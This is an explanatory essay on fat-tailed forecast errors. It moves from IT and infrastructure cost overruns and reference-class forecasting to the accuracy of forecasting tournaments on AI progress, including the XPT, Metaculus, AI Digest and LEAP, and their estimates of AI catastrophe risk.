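Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from links between the parts of an IT system. They simulated 5,000 projects, each with 300 components costing one unit apiece. In every project, 148 components had no connections, 150 had one to five, one had 25 and one had 75. One randomly chosen component then went over budget by a random amount of up to 280 units, and the same overrun spread to every component connected to it, directly or through other components.

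A fault that adds 100 units to an isolated component raises the project's cost from 300 to 400, a ratio of 1.3. If the same fault starts in the component with 75 connections, it adds 100 units to at least 76 components, and the ratio is 26 or more. Simulated overruns with ratios above 28.7 fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, though the fit was close to rejection (p = 0.07).

The simulation shows that connections can turn evenly spread faults into very uneven project costs, but it is weaker evidence about what happened in the real projects. The researchers took the maximum fault of 280 units from their own data, and the simulated power law begins at a ratio of 28.7, while the real one begins at 2. They acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on actual projects.

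A different explanation dominates the debate about transport projects, where most budgets are too low. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) attribute this to optimism and to planners who deliberately understate costs to win approval. They report that 86% of large transport projects go over budget and that the average overrun across all projects is 28%. As evidence of understatement, they cite interviews by transport scholar Martin Wachs in which forecasters described revising their figures to satisfy superiors.

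The paper answers two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope and to its complexity. They also object to measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build, and prefer the later budget at contract, which usually gives smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg and Ansar's team replies that decision-makers rely on the earlier budget. The team agrees that projects change in scope, but argues that planners underestimate those changes in project after project, so the bias is the root cause. Honest errors, the team says, would be overestimates about as often as underestimates.

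Costs can rise much further than they can fall, so an honest estimate of the most likely cost will be too low more than half the time. If costs follow a lognormal distribution whose mean is 28% above its most likely value, about 66% of projects will cost more than the most likely value. The observed share of 86% is well above this, so some bias in transport budgets is still likely.

By the same test, IT budgets show no general bias, since overruns and underruns were about equally common. Three researchers worked on both the 2018 paper and the IT study, which explains extreme overruns by connections between components. That explanation is much closer to the complexity that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had emphasised. Bias and complexity can both contribute, because bias shifts the centre of the forecast errors while chain reactions between components stretch the tail.

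### Overruns by type of project

Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu compiled data on 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024, Hurley reports for Boston University. More than 60% went over budget, and the average project cost 40% more than planned. The average overrun varied greatly by technology, according to Power Magazine.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
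| Nuclear power | 102.5% |
| Hydropower | 36.7% |
| Geothermal power | 20.7% |
| Coal, oil and gas power | 9.7% |
| Solar power | −2.2% |
| Transmission lines | −3.6% |

The risk of cost escalation was also much higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts. These figures do not measure the tails directly, because nuclear power's average could come from most plants costing double or from a few costing ten times as much. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) measures the upper tail in 11,011 projects. Among "modular natives", its term for projects that consist of many standard units, 8.3% overran by more than 50%, compared with 18.7% of other projects, which also had a fatter tail.

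The share for other types is close to the 18% for IT, but overruns beyond the threshold can differ greatly in size even when the shares are similar. For the Olympic Games, both typical and extreme overruns are large. Flyvbjerg et al. (2020), in *Regression to the tail*, found that every Games since 1960 had overrun, by an average of 172%, and that the overruns followed a power law. There have been only a few dozen Games in that time, so the shape of the tail is much less certain than the direction of the errors.

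### Reference-class forecasting

If overruns differ this much by type, a planner can learn a good deal from what happened to similar projects. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that forecasters neglect this information. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) reports that they considered this neglect perhaps the major source of forecasting error. In reference-class forecasting, which applies their advice, the planner chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their overruns and places the new project in that distribution. This is similar to building an interval from ranked past errors.

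The planner then picks an acceptable risk of overrun and adds the matching percentage, or uplift, to the budget. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives the road and rail uplifts below, except the middle rail figure. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), which used data on 245 dams, gives that figure and the dam uplifts.

| Reference class | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | 20% risk | 10% risk |
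|---|---|---|---|
| British roads | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Large dams | 26% | 99% | not given |

For a rail project with a budget of £4 billion, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds £1.6 billion for a 50% risk of overrun and £2.7 billion for a 10% risk. In the table, dams have a smaller typical overrun than rail projects but a much larger one at the 20% risk level, so the centre and the width of a forecast can need very different corrections. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which uses another set of hydroelectric projects, gives a similar uplift of 104% for a 20% risk.

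The right budget depends on who is paying. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend the mean for someone funding a large portfolio, because savings on some projects offset overruns on others, and a higher percentile, often the 80th, for someone with a single large project. For rail, the mean overrun of 45% lies between the median and the 80th percentile, so a budget at the 80th percentile is cautious. In the worked power law, however, the 80th percentile is 3.8 and the mean is 6, so someone who funded many such projects at the 80th percentile would run out of money even though four out of five would finish within budget.

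The method also depends on the choice of class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version in which planners start with their own estimate, judge how predictable such projects are and move the estimate towards the class average. With a class average overrun of 40%, a planner's estimate of 10% and a predictability of 0.3, the corrected overrun is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40), or 31%. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) warns that the method does not apply to radically different designs, which have no suitable class.

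When tails are fat, the worst past case is a poor guide to the worst possible one, and a better reference class cannot fix this. If a new outcome from the worked power law breaks the record, it has an even chance of being at least 78% above the old one. Critics of reference-class forecasting have pointed to the Edinburgh tram, whose cost exceeded an early forecast made with the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that projects should exceed an 80th-percentile forecast one time in five. They are right that one overrun proves little, and they cite a dozen evaluations in which the method did better than alternatives.

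### Yes-or-no forecasts and open-ended losses

Forecasting tournaments often score people on the probabilities they give for whether an event will happen. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, disagree about how much such forecasts reveal about fat-tailed losses. They initially agreed, and in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished predictions with a yes-or-no payoff from real exposures, whose size varies.

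In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall, because a fall, though unlikely, could be very large. Multiplying a threshold by the chance of exceeding it understates the expected loss above the threshold. Under a normal distribution, the expected loss is 1.14 times that product when the chance is 1%. Under a power law with exponent α, it is α/(α − 1) times the product, or 6 times when α is 1.2, and this ratio does not shrink as the threshold rises. More uncertainty can lower the chance of exceeding a threshold while raising the expected loss.

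In 2020, Taleb and colleagues extended the criticism to pandemics, whose death tolls have an estimated tail exponent below 1. They called the use of tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade" and recommended extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of a tail from the largest observations. Dutch engineers, for example, plan dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to assess tails. The organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting team's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors.

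Tetlock, Lu and Mellers consider the two approaches complementary. Better forecasters can raise more true alarms for the same number of false ones. In their illustration, when both groups catch half of all real events, superforecasters also raise an alarm for 16% of non-events and ordinary forecasters for 31%. Taleb is concerned with where to set the threshold for an alarm, and he would accept many false alarms to avoid a catastrophe. But somebody still has to decide which catastrophes are plausible enough to prepare for, and that requires at least a rough probability. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge that the benefit of superforecasting methods probably falls towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how rare events must be before it disappears.

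Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Probability Conflation* that a small error in a probability can become an enormous or even infinite error in the corresponding loss. In their power-law example, the value with a 1% chance of being exceeded is 46, and the value with a 0.5% chance is 83. They also argued that words such as "war" do not define an event, since a war can kill 200 people or a million, and questioned what practical difference it makes to refine a probability from 15% to 17%.

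They are right that the chance of crossing one threshold does not determine the expected loss, but forecasters can answer questions about several thresholds, and the answers together describe a tail. With an exponent of 1.2, the chance of exceeding 10 is 6.3% and the chance of exceeding 100 is 0.4%. The exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of these two chances, so accurate answers to both questions would be enough to calculate the full distribution and its mean of 6.

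The difficulty is that the forecasts must be very accurate. If forecasters put the probability of the rarer event at 1% instead of 0.4%, the implied tail exponent is 0.8 and the expected loss is infinite. Checking their accuracy would take a very long record, since 1,000 independent questions of this kind would produce about four events if the true rate were 0.4% and ten if it were 1%.

Tetlock and colleagues' argument is stronger for events whose severity does not depend on the forecast. They ask what a US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. If the distribution of possible death tolls in a pandemic stays the same, the chance of exceeding any given toll rises tenfold, however fat the tail is. The forecast does not determine how much to spend on preparation, but it is a good reason to spend more. To assess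 the tail itself, Tetlock and colleagues accept that researchers need full distributions and scoring rules that heavily penalise forecasters for giving a tiny probability to an event that then happens. They also announced studies to test superforecasters and subject specialists on long-term catastrophic risks.

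## Two forecasting tournaments with questions on AI, 2019 to 2025

In 2022, Tetlock's team ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked superforecasters and specialists about long-term risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. It also included short-range questions that now have answers. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, had already commissioned a tournament devoted to AI on the forecasting site Metaculus. In both tournaments, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests and overestimated progress on something else. These opposite errors can cancel out in an average over all the questions.

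### The Metaculus questions

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, compared those answers with Metaculus's own combination of its users' forecasts at the time each question closed. The questions covered the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks, computing power (such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chip), the number of papers researchers would post in a subfield by a certain date, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

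Prieto calculated the outcome percentile for each question and reversed the scale wherever a lower number meant faster progress, so a percentile above 50 always means that forecasters underestimated progress. Across all questions, the percentiles were spread from 0 to 100 about as evenly as a calibrated forecaster's would be, and a statistical test showed no sign of bias.

The results changed when Prieto split the questions by subject. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. The 95% confidence interval for the average benchmark percentile did not overlap with the intervals for computing power or papers, and it overlapped with the interval for economic indicators by only two percentage points.

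### How pooling hides opposite errors

Two biased sets of forecasts can look unbiased when combined. Suppose the forecasts are centred half a standard deviation too low on half the questions and half a standard deviation too high on the other half, and all the intervals are the right width. The table gives the rounded percentage of outcomes in each part of the forecast distribution.

| Where the outcome landed | Calibrated | Progress underestimated | Progress overestimated | Both halves pooled |
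|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5 | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| 5th to 25th | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 25th to 50th | 25 | 19 | 26 | 22 |
| 50th to 75th | 25 | 26 | 19 | 22 |
| 75th to 95th | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5 | 13 | 2 | 7 |

In the underestimated half, 69% of outcomes are above the median, compared with 31% in the overestimated half. Across all 69 questions, exactly 50% are above the median, and the 90% intervals contain 86% of outcomes. The difference between 86% and 90% is about three outcomes, too few to distinguish from chance.

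If half the intervals are centred one standard deviation too high and half one standard deviation too low, 26% of the pooled outcomes fall outside the 90% intervals, split evenly between the two sides. An analyst would probably conclude that the intervals were too narrow and recommend widening them all, although only their centres are wrong.

An analyst who tries many ways of splitting the record will eventually find a group that looks biased. Prieto grouped the questions by subject, which left little room for that. The differences are also fairly clear, since a regression placed each of the other three groups below the benchmark group with a p-value under 0.01. However, that test treats the questions as independent, and several questions about graphics chips depend on the same chip market.

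In the discussion below *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but suspected that forecasters had since become more bullish. Prieto thought the evidence of bias on the other subjects was weaker. The biggest misses on computing power came from a spike in chip prices. Disrupted supply chains and demand from cryptocurrency miners could explain the spike, and both were temporary. Counts of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The supercomputers in one question mostly run scientific simulations, so their total capacity is a poor measure of AI progress.

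Prieto considers but doubts the possibility that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while its practical effects and the attention it received lagged behind, which would explain the split. Prieto doubts this for the reasons above and because most of the questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT.

### Forecasts that were too bullish

When progress fell short of the Metaculus median forecast, the outcome was below the 10th percentile more than half the time. For a calibrated forecaster, this would happen one time in five.

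An error that large implies a serious fault in the forecasts. If errors are normally distributed, intervals half as wide as they should be would put 52% of the below-median outcomes under the 10th percentile. Intervals of the right width, centred one standard deviation too high, would put 46% there. The chip-price spike suggests that thin tails also contributed, since a forecaster extending a steady trend leaves little room for prices to jump. Prieto found no common cause behind the biggest surprises and did not think they were near misses, such as a record broken the day before the deadline.

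This record could pass Prieto's test for even spread because the test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, measures only the largest gap between the observed distribution and an even one. With 69 outcomes, that gap has to reach about 16 percentage points before the test rejects an even spread at the usual 5% level. The forecasts could therefore pass with up to about a quarter of the outcomes below the 10th percentile, two and a half times the correct share. This makes the lack of evidence for bias in the pooled record weak evidence that the forecasts were good.

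The accuracy scores were also modest. Metaculus used a base-2 logarithmic score that compares the probability a forecast gave the true value with the probability given by a flat distribution over the question's range. The tournament average was 0.70, so forecasts typically gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability as the flat distribution did. The average for all numeric questions on the site was 2.17, or 4.5 times as much. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the flat distribution.

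A Metaculus employee objected to both comparisons. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site and makes them harder. Even a perfect forecaster sometimes does worse than a flat distribution. When predicting the sum of two dice, a forecaster who knows the exact odds beats a flat distribution only two times in three, because sums such as 2 and 12 are less likely than it implies. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the site's own review of 152 resolved AI questions, found that Metaculus forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines.

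The score also cannot show whether a forecast is too narrow or too wide. On a question with a range of 0 to 100, a calibrated bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 would average about 0.70. An overprecise forecaster whose bell curve has a standard deviation of 10, but whose actual errors are a third larger than that implies, would have the same average.

Neither the time between a question's closing and its resolution nor the number of forecasters had a detectable effect on scores, though the number of forecasters ranged only from 25 to 100. Forecasts in a smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, whose forecasters included AI safety experts, scored better, averaging 1.77 on the 11 resolved numeric questions, and had no detectable bias. On the series' 23 yes-or-no questions, the forecasts seemed too cautious, so that a stated 70% should have been about 85%, but the uncertainty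 on that estimate is wide enough to include good calibration.

### Who took part in the XPT

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who answered up to 172 questions. They forecast alone, then in teams, and could revise their answers as they read each other's arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

The 169 included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to two posts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament: its own on nuclear risk and Williams's on biological risk. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reverses the two figures, but Hadshar's own table lists answers from 88 superforecasters on the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.

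### Four AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on the tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which measures how well a model answers questions about long passages. The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

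| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures make most sense as the forecast probability that AI would do at least as well as it did, because any exact test score is unlikely. Read this way, calibrated forecasts would average 50% over many questions. All eight figures are below 50%, so both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more on every question. Todd found the same order in more recent forecasts.

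One way to measure how surprising the four results are together is to multiply a group's four probabilities and calculate how often calibrated forecasts on independent questions would give a product that small. This would happen about 0.8% of the time for the superforecasters and about 13% of the time for the experts, so chance could plausibly account for the experts' record but not for the superforecasters'.

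That calculation makes the case look stronger than it is. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one independent observation than to four. The institute also chose to highlight these four from a set that included other indicators of AI progress, and may have done so because they were surprising.

In the first stage of the tournament, the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' MATH forecast for 2024 was a score of 55%. At about the time those forecasts were due, Google's Minerva model raised the best score from 7% to 50%, which the superforecasters had not expected. They raised their forecasts by the final stage. Even then, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, they left more room between their median and their 95th percentile than the experts did, but the experts' 95th percentile was higher, at 95%. The experts did better because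 their median was higher, at 80%.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology. The XPT included questions on the cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air. The table gives the median forecasts for 2024.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
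|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 1.7 times the superforecasters' median forecast and 2.1 times the experts'. The volume of carbon dioxide captured was 1/32 of the superforecasters' median and 1/60 of the experts'. Both groups expected too much progress, whereas the energy specialists whom Meng and colleagues studied had mostly expected too little by 2019. This is further evidence against a consistent bias in forecasts of energy technology. A cost can fall through many small improvements, while the total capture of a young industry depends on whether a few plants open on time.

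Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in all six cases in the two tables. That made them more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture and less accurate on AI, which may help explain why the institute found almost no difference in overall accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Like the pooled Metaculus percentiles, average accuracy is compatible with large differences between subjects, so the AI questions are a better guide to whom to trust on AI.

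### Simple rules and the median forecast

The institute also compared participants with two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule, but they did beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

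The rules did well partly because of the choice of questions. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and for those "no change" is nearly always right. Such a rule would have done badly on MATH after 2022, so its good average is weak evidence about how to forecast a field that is changing quickly.

Forecasters also tended to expect trends to slow down, which gives the trend rule an advantage whenever trends don't slow. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar describes a question about how efficiently developers could train an image-recognition system. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in the seven years to 2019, or about 72% a year. For 2024 to 2030, the superforecasters' forecasts implied growth of 23% to 58% a year and the experts' 41% to 70%, so even the highest were below the earlier rate. One team argued that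 such a rate "is often very hard to sustain". Others noted that the public record of results was rarely updated, so it might miss some progress.

Forecasters were similarly cautious about the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the cost had already reached $60 million in 2023. Some teams had argued that costs had stalled at around $10 million, that tighter budgets would hold them down, or that developers were running short of training data.

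The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's by roughly one standard deviation, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. There is only weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

Taking the median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared part and a personal part of the same typical size, the median of 89 forecasts removes nearly all of the personal part, but its typical error is only 29% smaller than a single forecaster's. Adding another thousand forecasters would barely reduce it further. Most participants expected slower AI progress than occurred, so the median forecast was also too slow.

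### Why the XPT figures do not measure interval width

The 9.3% probability for the MATH result places it at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' combined forecast, just inside a 90% interval. Coverage is the share of results that fall inside their intervals, so it can't be read from this one probability. If each group's forecast is treated as a single distribution, both groups' 90% intervals would have contained the results for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and only the superforecasters' interval would have missed the Olympiad result. Seven of the eight outcomes would then be inside, a coverage of 88%, which is close to the intended 90%. But all eight were on the same side of the median, so the fault that stands out is location bias, meaning that the forecasts were centred too low.

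Individual forecasters may still have given intervals that were much too narrow. If the group's 9.3% is an average, half the superforecasters could have given the MATH result a 2% chance and the other half nearly 17%. The result would then have fallen outside half of the superforecasters' 90% intervals. On hydrogen and carbon capture, the medians show how far off the central forecasts were, but not whether the ranges were wide enough to contain the outcome.

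Participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles on numeric questions, so an analyst could do a proper check by counting how many outcomes fell inside each person's 90% and 50% intervals. Counting separately for AI and climate technology would avoid mixing opposite errors. The result for any one subject would be rough, because there were 38 questions and not all were numeric.

Group ranges are a poor substitute for that count. Hadshar formed them from the medians of everyone's 5th and 95th percentiles. Suppose three forecasters give 90% ranges of 10 to 30, 40 to 60 and 70 to 90. The group range is 40 to 60, although two of the three gave the outcome at most a 5% chance of falling there. A range built this way reflects a typical individual's uncertainty but not the disagreement between individuals, so it will usually be too narrow when experts differ.

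### Estimates of AI catastrophe and extinction

For the XPT's long-range questions, forecasters estimated the chances of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period, and of AI-caused extinction, defined as a reduction of the human population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts that Hadshar reports for up to 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts.

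| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

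Different expectations about the speed of AI progress would explain only part of this disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between them fell from about nine to six. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other questions the teams argued about, such as whether an AI system could overcome the practical difficulty of killing people in remote places, and whether humans would give it control of critical systems.

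Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically, and suggest that people seek confirmation of their views when accurate feedback is far off. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. Participants offered other explanations, including comment threads that were too slow for proper argument and the number of dropouts. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

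The participating experts may also differ from specialists in general. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The 95% confidence intervals around the groups' median estimates of total extinction risk by 2100 are easy to misread. Their upper ends are only two to five times their lower ends, but the intervals measure how much the median might change with a different sample of forecasters and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty about the risk.

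The wording of a question can affect forecasts far more than the choice of respondents. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute was surprised by the size of the effect and expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but the XPT did not test it, and even a much weaker effect would be larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

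### Short-run accuracy and views on risk

Nobody will know for decades which long-range estimates were more accurate, so the organisers used substitute measures, such as paying participants for predicting each other's answers. The 20% of superforecasters who did this best gave a median extinction risk from AI of 0.088% by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best 20% of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top group had only five people.

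This skill at predicting other people's forecasts probably does not reflect knowledge of the risk. Superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting each other, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. That mistake would lower their score even if they were right about AI.

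Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions is a more direct test. The institute found that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

A modest correlation could have gone undetected. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from zero. Scores on a few dozen questions also involve considerable luck, which weakens any observed correlation. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. Many of the 38 questions also rewarded people for expecting little change, so a high score may be a poor measure of judgment about unprecedented events.

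The experts forecast the four AI results better, which is some reason to give more weight to their views on AI progress but only a weak reason to prefer their extinction estimates. A more informative question resolves in 2030. Participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would hardly distinguish the two groups.

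## Forecasts of AI made since late 2024

XPT participants made their forecasts just before the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters since late 2024 have had at least two years of rapid improvement in language models to learn from, and many expected it to continue. They still underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it, but the apparent size of this bias depends on which forecasts an analyst counts.

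### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, asked people to forecast the values of several indicators at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who could skip any question. They came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and were unusually bullish about AI progress. According to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction.

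Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has everyday computer tasks such as editing a document. The fifth benchmark was FrontierMath. A sixth question was about the combined annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a seventh was about the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

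| Measure | Figure shown at first | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
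| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If each outcome were equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least five of seven would fall on the same side 45% of the time, so this count is no evidence of bias.

Respondents' 80% intervals were much better calibrated than those in most psychology experiments. About 77% of the 906 usable intervals contained the outcome. But they concern only seven outcomes, and coverage could easily have been 65% or 90% with a different seven. Only a little over a third of the people who answered each question gave an interval, and they were probably the more careful ones. The coverage for OSWorld also seems to have been calculated from an earlier best score of 66.3%, so the true coverage is probably lower.

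The accurate median forecast for FrontierMath combined two groups of respondents who erred in opposite directions. In December 2024, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

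Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Many respondents did not extrapolate from earlier scores, and many thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. AI Digest also told them that the best score was 35%, when a US government test had already put OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The forecast rise from 35% to 62% multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. The same increase in odds from 45% would have given a forecast of about 71%, so the outdated baseline accounts for a little under half of the 20-point miss.

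The SWE-bench Verified score fell short of forecasts. Some respondents started from o3's reported 72%, which was too high a baseline because it allowed five attempts at each problem and AI Digest counted only single attempts. Others expected the score to reach the benchmark's practical ceiling of about 90%, because companies compete on it and scores often rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and suspects that the shortfall may have been due to chance.

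### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The three companies' revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. Epoch AI checked whether forecasters had confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to the annualised figure, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were vague. This confusion therefore probably explains little of the gap.

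The starting figure was again out of date. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. In proportional terms, the outdated baseline explains about half of the miss. The other half is because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

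Respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of about three, a proportionally larger error than on revenue. Yet more of the intervals for public concern contained the outcome, so those ranges must have been proportionally wider. Some expected job losses to bring AI to the top of people's worries in 2025, which did not happen.

AI Digest also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its published rating of its models' risk in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without human control), 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. The first three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so that question has no answer. If the three increases were independent, the forecasts imply about a 12% chance that all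 would happen, which is weak evidence of underestimation. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it defined the category, so that result is less clear than the others.

### An expert panel's ranges for FrontierMath

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in 2025, repeats its surveys every month so researchers can follow how forecasts change. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation, plus prizes for accuracy.

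People with ties to the effective altruism movement made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of those who responded but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed.

For most quantities, panellists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so their ranges are 50% intervals. The table shows the median expert answer for each percentile of the best FrontierMath score. When the experts answered in mid-2025, the best score they were shown was 19%.

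| By the end of | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23% | 31% | 41% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
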